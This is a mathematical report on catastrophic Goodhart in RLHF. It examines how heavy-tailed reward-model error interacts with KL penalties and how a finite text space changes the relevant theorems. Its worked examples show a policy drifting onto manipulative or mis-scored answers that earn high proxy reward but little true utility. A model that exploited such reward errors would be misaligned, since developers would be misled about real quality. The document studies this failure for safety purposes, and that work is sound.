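# What heavy-tail results mean for language models with finite output spaces

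## Heavy-tailed reward error and the finiteness of text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements of answers, train a second neural network to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well under that network. The scores contain errors, so a model optimised hard enough may produce answers that score well because of the errors rather than because they are good. Developers usually guard against this by penalising the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, which means, roughly, that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

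The proof concerns quantities with no largest value. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so some text has the highest score, and no distribution with a highest value is formally heavy-tailed. The theorem therefore never strictly applies to such a model. It might still describe the model well, much as equations for a continuous fluid describe water, which consists of separate molecules. Whether it does depends on how a few texts with extreme scores behave among a vast number of ordinary ones.

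### Reward, error and the price of moving

The network that supplies the scores is the reward model, and the score it assigns to a text is the proxy reward, U. What the developers want from the text is its true utility, V, which nobody can read off directly. The error X is the difference between them:

U = V + X

The equation holds by definition, because X is defined as U minus V. The assumptions come later, in claims about how X is distributed and whether it is independent of V.

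The language model before RLHF is the base policy, π₀. For a given prompt it assigns a probability to every text it could write, so one can treat it as a probability distribution over texts. Training replaces π₀ with another distribution, π, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all texts y, and the natural logarithm gives the result in nats. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and becomes large when π often produces texts that π₀ almost never produces. A closely related quantity is surprisal, which is minus the natural logarithm of a probability. A text that the base policy produces once in a million answers has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, and a policy that produced only that text would have the same KL divergence from the base.

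In RLHF with a KL penalty, developers look for the policy that maximizes

E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where the KL coefficient β (beta) is the price in reward of each nat. Some implementations adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. The hope is that the reward model is accurate on texts like those the base policy writes, so that a policy which stays close to the base also stays where the scores deserve trust.

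The maximization has an exact solution, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, write as

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / E_π₀[exp(U/β)]

This is exponential tilting, which multiplies each text's base probability by exp(U/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, ten extra units of reward multiply a text's probability by about 22,000 relative to other texts. The rescaling divides by the moment-generating function of U under the base policy, evaluated at 1/β. If this is infinite, the rescaling is impossible, no optimal policy exists, and the penalized objective can grow without limit.

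### Heavy and light tails

The tail function of a random quantity, F̄(x), is the probability that the quantity exceeds x. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

In words, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every decaying exponential. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, instead use the moment-generating function, calling a distribution heavy-tailed if E[e^(tX)] is infinite for every t > 0 and light-tailed otherwise. The two definitions differ only for tails that fall in irregular steps. The upper tail of a light-tailed distribution always lies below some decaying exponential.

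| Distribution | Tail function | Chance of exceeding 20 | Surprisal of that event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1 | close to e^(−x²/2) / (x√(2π)) for large x | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 204 nats |
| Exponential, mean 1 | e^(−x) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 20 nats |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | x⁻³ for x ≥ 1 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 nats |

Multiplying the Gaussian tail by e^(tx) gives a product that goes to zero for every t, so the Gaussian is light-tailed. For the exponential distribution, the product is e^((t−1)x), which goes to zero when 0 < t < 1, and one such t is enough to make the distribution light-tailed. For the Pareto distribution, the product is e^(tx)/x³, which goes to infinity for every positive t, so the distribution is heavy-tailed. The Weibull tail e^(−√x) is also heavy, even though it eventually falls faster than any power law.

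The consequence for a KL penalty is easier to see in terms of surprisal. Reaching a level x takes about x²/2 nats under the Gaussian, x nats under the exponential and 3 ln x nats under the Pareto. Doubling a Pareto-distributed reward therefore takes 3 ln 2, or about 2.1, more nats, whatever the starting value.

### Four theorems about the KL penalty

Theorems 1 to 4 of Kwa and colleagues concern KL divergence. Theorem 1 is about distributions over real numbers. If Q is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for every M and every ε > 0 there is a distribution P with mean above M and KL(P‖Q) < ε. In the proof, P is constructed by moving a small amount of probability onto extreme values. Theorem 2 covers light-tailed Q, for which an upper bound on KL(P‖Q) implies an upper bound on the mean of P, and the mean of P approaches the mean of Q as the divergence goes to zero.

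Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models under three conditions on text generation and reward. Each step must be deterministic, meaning that choosing a token (a word or piece of a word) appends it to the text. Every text must end, either at an end-of-sequence token or at a length limit. The reward may depend only on the finished text. If these conditions hold and the average reward of each text, with texts drawn from π₀, is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for every M and every ε > 0, there is a policy π with E_π[U] > M and a KL divergence from π₀ below ε. The published statement uses a divergence averaged over the steps of generation, but the proof also bounds the divergence between the distributions over whole texts.

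Corollary 1 applies when V is light-tailed and the error makes U heavy-tailed. In that case, there are policies whose KL divergence shrinks to zero while their proxy reward goes to infinity and their true utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Theorems 1 to 3 and the corollary do not require X and V to be independent.

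The word "catastrophic" can mislead. The paper grew out of an online essay, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, and a reader there objected that ending up where one started is not a catastrophe. The essay's writers replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses an old skill while learning a new one. The corollary proves that bad policies with excellent scores exist, but leaves open whether training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, and that V might then grow as well.

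Theorem 4 is the reassuring one. Let U = X + V, where X and V are independent and both light-tailed, V has no upper bound, and U has a continuous distribution. Write π*(β) for the policy that maximizes E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀). Then

E[V(π*(β))] → ∞ as β → 0⁺

so a weaker penalty eventually brings as much true utility as anyone could want. The theorem as printed omits independence, but the heading above it and the paper's later discussion of assumptions both include it. A further restriction hides in the word "light-tailed". If U has the exponential tail e^(−x), the average of exp(U/β) is already infinite at β = 1, so for smaller β there is no optimal policy whose utility one could follow to a limit. The limit makes sense only when the tail of U falls faster than every exponential, as a Gaussian tail does.

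### Two theorems about selecting high scores

Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a cruder form of optimization. It keeps only outcomes with U ≥ t, in the same relative proportions as under the base policy, and raises the threshold t. The theorems concern E[V | X + V ≥ t], the average true utility of the outcomes kept.

The warning, Theorem 5, has these conditions:

- X and V are independent, and V has a finite mean.
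- X is subexponential: for two independent copies, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞.
- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by a margin: t^p · F̄_V(t) / F̄_X(t) → 0 for some p > 1.

Under these conditions, E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t grows, so in the limit, selecting for high scores yields no more utility on average than not selecting. The proof also assumes, for convenience, that V has a probability density. Subexponentiality is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. Foss and colleagues connect it with the principle of a single big jump, which says that a sum of such quantities becomes very large because one term is very large, not because several are moderately large. A very high score then almost always combines a huge error with an ordinary utility. Zhang and colleagues use "sub-exponential" in its other common sense, for tails that fall at least as fast as an exponential.

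Theorem 6 again requires X and V to be independent. V must also have a finite mean and no upper bound, and the tail of X must shrink fast enough that F̄_X(t + 1) / F̄_X(t) → 0. Then E[V | X + V > t] → ∞. A Gaussian error satisfies the tail condition, but an exponential error does not, because its ratio is 1/e at every t. An exponential error is not subexponential either, so neither theorem covers it.

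Critics have attacked the independence assumption most. One commentator on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* pointed out that an expert's rating may track the quality of ordinary proposals but lose all connection with it when a proposal is skilfully manipulative. Such an error depends on the kind of text and does not act like random noise. Kwa and colleagues concede the point and give an example of how fragile the good outcome is. Let utility V be Gaussian with variance 1. Let the error X be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. If it had variance 4 everywhere, selection would drive V to infinity. With the smaller error, however, selection for very high scores finds almost only texts with V at most 1, because a high score is more likely to come from a large error than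 from a large utility, and large errors occur only when V is between −1 and 1.

### Finitely many texts

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and writes texts of 133 tokens, one of the two lengths Kwa and colleagues used in their experiments. It can write 32,000¹³³, or about 10⁵⁹⁹, different texts. Including shorter texts increases the count by about one part in 32,000. At 1,024 tokens, the other length, the count is about 10⁴⁶¹³. These numbers are far too large to enumerate, but only their finiteness matters for the definition of a heavy tail.

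Suppose the reward model assigns one fixed, finite score to every text. Since there are finitely many scores, there is a largest one, M. For every x at or above M, the tail function F̄(x) is zero, so e^(tx) · F̄(x) is also zero and cannot go to infinity. The moment-generating function is finite too, since E[e^(tU)] ≤ e^(tM) for every t > 0. The same reasoning covers V and X, which also take one value for each text. None of the three is therefore heavy-tailed, however large M is and however the base policy spreads its probability. Foss and colleagues state the general fact as the contrapositive, that every heavy-tailed distribution assigns some probability to values above any given level.

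Theorem 3 assumes a heavy-tailed reward over texts, which conflicts with the paper's description of RLHF. In that description, every text ends at an end-of-sequence token or "above a certain length", so there are finitely many texts, and a reward that takes finitely many values cannot be heavy-tailed. Random noise in the scoring would not resolve the conflict, because the theorem concerns the average reward of each text.

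The finite number of possible texts also rules out conditions required by the theorems that guarantee good results, so it is not enough reason to call the warning irrelevant to language models.

| Theorem | Kind of optimization | Conclusion | Condition that finite text breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KL divergence | unlimited mean at almost no divergence | Q heavy-tailed |
| 2 | KL divergence | limited mean at limited divergence | none |
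| 3 | KL divergence | unlimited reward at almost no divergence | reward heavy-tailed under π₀ |
| 4 | KL penalty | V grows without limit as β → 0 | V without upper bound; U continuous |
| 5 | conditioning on high U | V returns to its base average | X subexponential |
| 6 | conditioning on high U | V grows without limit | V without upper bound |

Theorem 4 fails for two reasons. True utility has a largest value over finitely many texts, so no policy can push its average to infinity. The proof also relies on a continuous distribution to find a reward level that the optimal policy exceeds exactly half the time, but U takes only finitely many values, each with positive probability. Theorem 6 fails because V has an upper bound. Its limit is also undefined, because no text passes the threshold once t is above M, which leaves nothing to average.

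As β shrinks, exponential tilting instead favours the highest-scoring text over any lower-scoring one by a factor that grows without bound. That text ends up with nearly all the probability, or shares it with any others that tie for the top score. Raising the threshold t to M has the same end point. Zhang and colleagues analyse this set of top-scoring responses in a related problem, where the constraint is a Rényi divergence, which is stricter than KL. If the base policy gives the set a total probability m, a policy can move entirely onto it once the divergence budget reaches −ln m. They regard this case as degenerate and rare in continuous problems, where m is usually zero. For a model that gives every text some probability, m is positive and the required budget is finite. Assumptions about tails do not determine whether the top-scoring text has high, ordinary or low utility.

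Only Theorem 2 survives intact, and its guarantee is weaker than it seems. The gain in reward vanishes as the KL divergence approaches zero, but the theorem puts no bound on the gain at any given divergence. Suppose the base policy's average reward is zero, and a single text has a reward of one billion and a surprisal of 100 nats. A policy that writes this text once in a million answers, and otherwise copies the base policy, gains 1,000 units of reward at a KL divergence of less than a ten-thousandth of a nat. This is consistent with Theorem 2, but nobody who trained that model would notice the difference between this gain and the unlimited reward of Theorem 1.

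So finiteness refutes neither the warning nor the reassurance. Both describe limits that a language model never reaches, and the useful questions concern behaviour at the rewards, divergences and probabilities that occur in practice.

### "Effectively heavy-tailed"

Kwa and colleagues grant in a footnote that a distribution over a finite set cannot technically be heavy-tailed, and that a finite context window allows only finitely many inputs. They call a distribution of reward or error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches "sufficiently large values" and is "well-modeled by a heavy-tailed distribution on its support" (the set of values that can occur).

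That repair is sensible, and some notion like it is unavoidable. Elsewhere, the paper states that a light-tailed or bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart. This must mean a sufficiently low bound, since otherwise every language model with a length limit would already be safe. But the footnote gives no threshold, and each of its two conditions leaves something unspecified.

One is how large "sufficiently large" is. Rewards have no natural unit: multiply every score and β by a thousand, and the optimal policy stays the same. Nor does the type of tail settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues sort tails by an inequality,

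P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(t/K)^θ)

in which θ = 2 corresponds to Gaussian-like tails, θ = 1 to exponential ones and θ below 1 to heavy ones. A quantity whose absolute value never exceeds M satisfies it for every θ at once, provided that K is at least M/(ln 2)^(1/θ). For finite text, then, the label θ is uninformative by itself, and all the information is in the size of K. Even without a cut-off, a light tail can produce large values more often than a heavy one over a long stretch. An exponential distribution with mean 10 gives a higher chance of exceeding x than the Pareto distribution with exponent 3 for every x from just above 1 to about 150, where both chances are near 3 in ten million.

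β sets the scale for judging whether a reward is large. Exponential tilting multiplies a text's base probability, e^(−s) for surprisal s, by exp(r/β), where r is the text's reward above the base average. The product passes 1 when r/s, the text's reward per nat of surprisal, exceeds β, and around that point the text begins to take probability from ordinary answers. If β is 1, an r of 50 is enormous for a text with a surprisal of 10 nats but negligible for one with a surprisal of 1,000. The footnote mentions neither surprisal nor β, so a reader cannot tell whether a given maximum reward counts as large.

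The other open question is over what range the heavy-tailed law must fit. Strictly, the range cannot be the whole support, because any heavy-tailed law gives some probability to rewards above M, where the true probability is zero, so the fit has to stop somewhere before that cut-off. Drawing texts from the base policy can check only part of the remaining range. A sample of N texts is likely to contain events of probability about 1/N but little that is rarer. This limit, the sampling reach, is about 14 nats for a million texts. By comparison, if a model chose each token uniformly at random, every one of the 10⁵⁹⁹ texts above would have a surprisal of about 1,380 nats. A heavy-tailed law might therefore match the first 14 nats perfectly and fail beyond them, or the tail might look Gaussian in the sample even though a few unsampled texts have extremely high scores.

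The theorems about utility depend on the tails of X and V, but a researcher with a reward model observes only U. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed U as strong evidence that X is light-tailed. They acknowledge that heavy tails in X and V could cancel in the sum, but do not expect this in practice. A bad text with a wildly inflated score would show up in U if someone found it. The tail matters only as far out as the optimizer can reach, which depends on β, the number of samples and the search method.

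## A power-law reward with a largest possible value

Kwa and colleagues prove Theorem 1 by constructing a distribution and showing that it has a high mean and a small KL divergence. We can try the same method on a reward that has a maximum to see how much of the result still holds.

### The proof of Theorem 1

Let Q be a heavy-tailed reward distribution, shifted so that its mean is zero. Let c be the target gain in mean reward, and t a reward level greater than c. The new distribution P_t gives rewards above t a total probability of c/t and all other rewards the remaining 1 − c/t. Within each group, the relative probabilities are the same as under Q.

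For large t, the construction adds c/t − F̄(t) of probability to rewards above t and takes it from rewards whose average is below zero. The mean therefore rises by more than

(c/t − F̄(t)) · t = c − t · F̄(t)

The ratio of new to old probability is constant within each group, which leaves only two terms in the KL divergence:

KL(P_t‖Q) = (1 − c/t) · ln[(1 − c/t) / (1 − F̄(t))] + (c/t) · ln[(c/t) / F̄(t)]

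The first term vanishes as t grows. The second is at most (c/t) · s(t), where s(t) = −ln F̄(t) is the surprisal of exceeding t.

The argument takes t to infinity so that t · F̄(t) and s(t)/t both vanish. The first vanishes for every distribution with a finite mean, often early. For a Pareto tail with exponent 3, it is already 0.0001 at t = 100. The second vanishes because the tail is heavy, which means that s(t) eventually drops below a · t for any positive a, however small. The cost then drops below a · c, so it goes to zero while the gain stays near c or above it.

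Lighter tails give a different result. With an exponential tail, s(t) equals t, and the KL divergence approaches c nats as t increases. With a Gaussian tail, s(t) is about t²/2, so the KL divergence grows without limit.

With c fixed, the gain stays finite. Kwa and colleagues use the example of a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail is close to a Pareto tail with exponent 3. They give the rewards above t a total probability of t^(−0.8), which shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t. As t increases, the mean reward then grows without limit, roughly as 1.5 · t^0.2, while the divergence still goes to zero.

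### Stopping at the cut-off

The base policy's reward now follows the Pareto law with exponent 3 up to a cut-off M, and M receives all the probability that the law assigns to higher values. The chance of a reward of at least x is x⁻³ for every x from 1 to M, so the chance of scoring exactly M is M⁻³. Rounding the rewards to the nearest hundredth would leave finitely many values and hardly change the figures below.

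The recipe cannot increase t beyond M. At t = M, it raises the probability of the top reward to 10/M and scales down all other probabilities in proportion. The table is an original calculation, since Kwa and colleagues do not work out a truncated case. The last column gives the largest possible gain for a Gaussian reward with standard deviation 1 at the same divergence.

| Cut-off M | Base probability of M | New probability of M | Gain in mean reward | KL divergence (nats) | Gaussian gain |
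|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 9.85 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 10.0 | 0.00029 | 0.024 |

The Gaussian column comes from exponential tilting. Tilting a Gaussian with standard deviation σ raises its mean by σ²/β and gives a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is σ · √(2 · KL). With σ = 1, a gain of 10 requires 50 nats, even though this Gaussian is slightly wider than the Pareto reward, whose standard deviation is about 0.87. For an exponential reward with mean 1, the same gain requires 10 − ln 11, or about 7.6 nats.

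For large M, the Pareto policy's KL divergence from the base policy is close to (10/M) · (ln(10M²) − 1). It shrinks as M grows but is positive for every M. This is the only way the cut-off weakens Theorem 1. The effect is very small when the cut-off is a million but large when it is low. With M = 10, for example, no policy can gain more than about 8.5, because the base average is about 1.5.

The height of the cut-off also matters much more than the exponent. Under a Pareto law with exponent 30, the chance of a reward above 2 is only about one in a billion. But if the law continues to M = 10⁶, a gain of 10 still requires only 0.004 nats. The surprisal of the top reward is ten times as large as with exponent 3, but a reward of a million is large enough to outweigh this.

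These policies score high but do little damage. With M = 10⁶, the policy writes a top-scoring text once in 100,000 answers and otherwise copies the base policy. If the true utilities of any two texts differ by at most 10, average utility changes by at most 0.0001, which agrees with Corollary 1. A training run would also have to find such a text, which the base policy writes only once in 10¹⁸ answers.

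### When one text takes over the policy

So far the calculation shows only that cheap, high-scoring policies exist. To learn which policy a KL penalty favours, it helps to rewrite the penalized objective. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an identity that holds for any reward with an upper bound, and therefore for any reward on finitely many texts:

E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β · [ln Z − KL(π‖π*)], where Z = E_π₀[exp(U/β)]

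Here π* is the exponentially tilted policy. The divergence on the right is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best possible value of the objective is

β · ln E_π₀[exp(U/β)]

The exponential form is older than RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

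Consider a base policy with one unusual text. Its surprisal is s, its reward is r above the base average, and all other texts score close to the average. Measured from that average, the best value of the objective is approximately

β · ln(1 + e^(r/β − s))

and the share of the tilted policy that goes to the unusual text is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(s − r/β))

The text is irrelevant when r/β is well below s, but when r/β is well above s, the tilted policy almost always produces it and the objective is about r − βs. The change happens at r/s = β, the threshold for reward per nat given earlier. This derivation is original to this report, but it only applies the identity to the simplest case.

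The change is abrupt when surprisals are large. For a text with r = 100 and s = 100, the share is 0.8% at β = 1.05, 50% at β = 1 and 99.5% at β = 0.95. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) states that, of any two responses, the one that was rarer in the base model becomes the more likely when its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the difference in their log base probabilities. The paper uses this to explain why reward training can produce seemingly sudden changes in behaviour.

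None of this requires a tail. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a finite output space with one good output and a set of bad ones. The base policy produces a bad output with probability ε, and an automated judge mistakenly scores each bad output γ higher than the good one. Stated as a price per nat, their condition for enough optimization pressure to expose the error includes

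β ≤ γ / ln[(1 − ε)/ε]

The right-hand side is almost equal to the bad outputs' reward per nat. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.072, and at β = 0.05 the tilted policy produces bad outputs 99.8% of the time. The judge in this example has only two possible scores, and if the correct score for the bad outputs is −1, its mean squared error under the base policy is 0.000004.

Reward per nat also controls how much a policy can gain within a fixed KL limit. If a policy writes the unusual text with an extra probability α and otherwise copies the base, its mean reward rises by αr. Its KL divergence from the base is at most αs, because KL divergence is convex. The gain per nat is therefore at least r/s, and usually more when α is small. With M = 10⁶, r/s is about 24,000 for the top reward.

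The penalized optimum is very different from the low-KL policies of Theorem 1. Once r/s exceeds β by more than a small margin, the tilted policy produces the extreme text nearly all the time, and its KL divergence is nearly s nats. With β = 1 and M = 10⁶, the tilted policy has a KL divergence of 41 nats and produces only top-scoring texts, while the Theorem 1 policy has a KL divergence of 0.00029 nats and produces one such text in 100,000 answers.

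### Gradual and sudden shifts

Real policies have many texts at many reward levels, so a text whose reward per nat exceeds β still shares the tilted policy's probability with others that also exceed it. An original argument shows how the tail affects this division. Texts that score around x contribute roughly e^(x/β − s(x)) to Z, so the levels with the largest x/β − s(x) hold most of the probability.

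For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, this exponent is about x/β − x²/2, with a single peak at x = 1/β. As β falls, the peak moves up smoothly, so the policy passes through every intermediate level of reward. For the Pareto reward, the exponent is x/β − 3 ln x. It falls until x = 3β and rises afterwards, so its largest value is at one end of the range. The tilted policy then has two clusters, one of ordinary answers and one at or just below the cut-off, with little in between.

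For M = 100, moving to the top reward gains 98.5 over 13.8 nats, or 7.1 per nat. At β = 10, answers scoring below 50 still make up 97% of the tilted policy. At β = 5, they make up only 0.25%, and answers scoring exactly 100 make up 84%. The change happens at a β of about 360 for M = 10⁴ and about 24,000 for M = 10⁶. A developer who lowered β step by step could therefore see little change in the model's behaviour before it changed completely.

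### Heavy tails as unlimited reward per nat

The formal definition of a heavy tail turns out to be a statement about reward per nat. In logarithms, it requires tx − s(x) to go to infinity for every t > 0. If so, s(x) is eventually smaller than tx however small t is, and s(x)/x goes to zero. Conversely, if s(x)/x goes to zero, then s(x) eventually stays below tx/2, and tx − s(x) exceeds tx/2, which goes to infinity. A distribution is therefore heavy-tailed exactly when

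x / s(x) → ∞ as x → ∞

Subtracting the base average from x does not affect the limit, so for a heavy-tailed reward, some level of reward exceeds its KL penalty at any β. A policy that writes only texts scoring above x, in their base proportions, has a KL divergence of exactly s(x), so the comparison applies to sets of texts as well as single texts. The equivalence and the following values are this report's own calculations.

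| Reward distribution | Reward per nat at 10 nats | At 100 nats | At 1,000 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, variance 1 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.045 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 2.7 | 3 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹⁴¹ |

The Pareto row also shows why no computed reward can follow such a law indefinitely. The largest number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and this law reaches it at 266 nats. The question is how large a reward gets before it departs from the law.

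When the set of possible texts is finite, the limit no longer applies, but some text or set of texts still has the highest reward per nat. When β is well above that value, the tilted policy stays close to the base policy. At lower β, texts with unusual scores begin to affect the policy. Only measurement can determine how much reward per nat real reward models give.

### Guarantees for bounded rewards

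If every reward on finite text has a maximum, theorems about bounded rewards apply to all such rewards. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives several upper bounds on how much reward a policy can gain at a given KL divergence. These bounds all depend on the distribution of reward under the base policy, and no training algorithm can exceed them.

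The main one concerns sub-Gaussian rewards, for which some σ satisfies

ln E_π₀[exp(λ(U − μ))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ

where μ is the base average of U. The log-expectation identity leads to the ceiling in two steps. No policy can do better than the optimum, so for every β > 0

E_π[U] − μ ≤ β · KL(π‖π₀) + β · ln E_π₀[exp((U − μ)/β)]

The sub-Gaussian condition limits the last term to at most σ²/(2β). Setting β = σ/√(2 · KL) then bounds the gain by σ · √(2 · KL), which a Gaussian reward attains. For sub-gamma rewards, which lie between Gaussian and exponential ones, Mroueh adds a term proportional to the KL divergence to this bound.

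For bounded rewards, Mroueh uses Pinsker's inequality. Under this inequality, the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of texts differ by at most √(KL/2). If the highest and lowest rewards are R apart, the gain is therefore at most R · √(KL/2). He considers bounded rewards unrealistic because a typical reward model ends in a linear layer with no built-in limit. With finitely many possible texts, the rewards are bounded anyway, but the resulting guarantee can be too loose to be useful.

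The policy for M = 10⁶ has a KL divergence of 0.00029 nats and gains 10, while Pinsker's inequality allows a gain of about 12,000. Putting β = 33,400 into the inequality for general policies shows that no policy with this divergence can gain more than 10.04, so this policy is nearly optimal and Pinsker's bound is about 1,200 times too high. Pinsker's bound assumes that the policy could move 1.2% of the probability to the top reward. Because the top reward has a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸, a policy with this divergence can move only a thousandth of a percent there.

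The sub-Gaussian bound is also too loose to give a useful guarantee. The truncated Pareto reward is sub-Gaussian, as every bounded reward is, but no σ below about 110,000 satisfies the condition. With that σ, the ceiling on the gain is still about 2,600. Using the reward's standard deviation, 0.87, as σ would give a much lower ceiling, but it does not satisfy the condition. These figures are original calculations. A developer cannot justify a bound on reward hacking by sampling rewards and measuring their standard deviation, because it is under 1 whether the cut-off is a thousand or a million.

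### The limit of a vanishing penalty

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), which applies statistical physics to agents that move between discrete states, expands Z in a form that shows how the tilted policy settles on the top-scoring texts as β goes to zero. If the top reward is M,

Z = e^(M/β) · [q₀ + q₁ · e^(−Δ/β) + …]

where q₀ is the base probability of the top reward, q₁ that of the next-highest reward, and Δ the gap between the two rewards. The first term dominates once β is small enough. Texts that share the top reward keep their relative base probabilities, since the tilt multiplies each of them by the same factor. Dymetman proves this for rewards of 0 and 1, where the limit is the base policy restricted to texts with reward 1.

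The expansion also shows how small β may have to be. If the second-highest reward is more likely than the highest under the base policy, the highest overtakes it only when β is below Δ / ln(q₁/q₀), where Δ is the gap between the two rewards. For a gap of 0.1 and a base log-probability 40 nats lower for the highest reward, that threshold is β = 0.0025. The final change in behaviour may therefore require a penalty far weaker than any that developers use, and the policy's behaviour at larger β can matter more than its limit as β approaches zero.

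Actual training may reach yet another policy, because a neural network cannot represent every possible one. Dymetman compares two candidates in an example with five outputs, three of them valid. One candidate produces a valid output 93% of the time and nearly reproduces the base proportions among valid outputs. The other produces a valid output 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. For a small enough β, the second scores higher on the objective, because the difference in average reward outweighs the KL penalty. He argues that training under a very weak penalty therefore tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs.

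True utility in the exact limit is the average V of the top-scoring texts, weighted by their base probabilities. What that average is depends on how V and X vary together. If they are exactly independent under the base policy, the result is surprisingly good. Since U = V + X, the tilt factor exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), and each factor acts on its own variable. For a finite set of texts it follows that

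E[V(π*(β))] = E_π₀[V · exp(V/β)] / E_π₀[exp(V/β)]

Average utility no longer depends on the error X. It never falls as β decreases, and in the limit it reaches the highest V of any text the base policy can produce, even if some errors are a million times larger than any utility. This original derivation works because independence requires some text to have both the largest error and the largest utility.

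The good result depends on holding β fixed. If the developer adjusts β to meet a KL target, a large error uses up the KL budget. Let V be approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1, rounded and truncated far from its centre so that it takes finitely many values. The next table compares a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1 to the truncated Pareto error, again assuming exact independence.

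| Error X | What the developer fixes | β | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | KL = 5, or β = 0.447 | 0.447 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Pareto, cut-off 10⁶ | KL = 5 | about 25,000 | 5 | 0.00004 |
| Pareto, cut-off 10⁶ | β = 0.447 | 0.447 | about 44 | 2.24 |

With a KL divergence target of 5 nats, the Pareto error raises β to about 25,000. At that value, differences in utility have almost no influence, and all of the allowed divergence goes toward increasing the error. Proxy reward rises by more than 100,000 while true utility hardly moves, which is catastrophic Goodhart on a finite set. Kwa and colleagues expected this outcome when a developer caps the KL divergence. They reasoned informally that a policy that already gets most of its reward from rare extreme errors loses little reward when quality falls.

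Exact independence is a strong assumption, and without it a fixed β can fail too. For example, a base policy might give three kinds of answers. Ordinary answers have U = 0 and V = 0. Good answers have U = 10 and V = 10, and producing one has a surprisal of 10 nats under the base policy. A manipulative answer has U = 20, V = 0 and a surprisal of 40 nats.

| β | Share of ordinary answers | Share of good answers | Share of the manipulative answer | Average V |
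|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 99.99% | 0.005% | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 0.0005 |

Good answers have 1 unit of reward per nat of surprisal and become the most likely when β falls below 1. The manipulative answer has 0.5 units per nat, so at β = 0.5 it is only as likely as ordinary answers, and good answers still have nearly all the probability. It has 10 more units of reward than good answers but 30 more nats of surprisal, so it becomes the most likely only when β falls below 1/3. Reducing the penalty β from 2 to 0.5 would raise true utility to 10, but reducing it further to 0.25 would bring true utility back almost to zero.

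## How sample size and text length decide whether a cut-off tail acts heavy

The optimal policy under a KL penalty depends on every possible text, including texts that nobody will ever sample, but training algorithms and researchers measuring a reward model work with samples. A cut-off affects a sample only if some draws reach it, so a reward with a fixed maximum can look heavy-tailed in a small sample and light-tailed in a large one.

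### Soft and hard truncation

Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Understanding Heavy Tails in a Bounded World*, asked how much heavy-tailed behaviour remains when a physical limit cuts off a power law. Their examples include a common file system that allows no file above 4 gigabytes and an insurer whose reinsurance contract caps its loss from a single event.

Their model starts from independent draws H₁, …, Hₙ with a power-law tail of exponent α. For positive quantities, each observation is

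X_j = H_j if H_j ≤ M_n, and X_j = M_n + R_j otherwise

where R_j is zero or has a light tail. With R_j = 0, this is the truncated Pareto reward from the earlier calculations. The cut-off M_n may grow with the sample size n. If it stayed fixed while n went to infinity, the cut-off would win every time, and the limit would reveal nothing about samples of ordinary size.

The expected number of draws beyond the cut-off is n · P(H > M_n), and the two main regimes depend on its limit:

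- Truncation is soft if n · P(H > M_n) → 0.
- Truncation is hard if n · P(H > M_n) → ∞.

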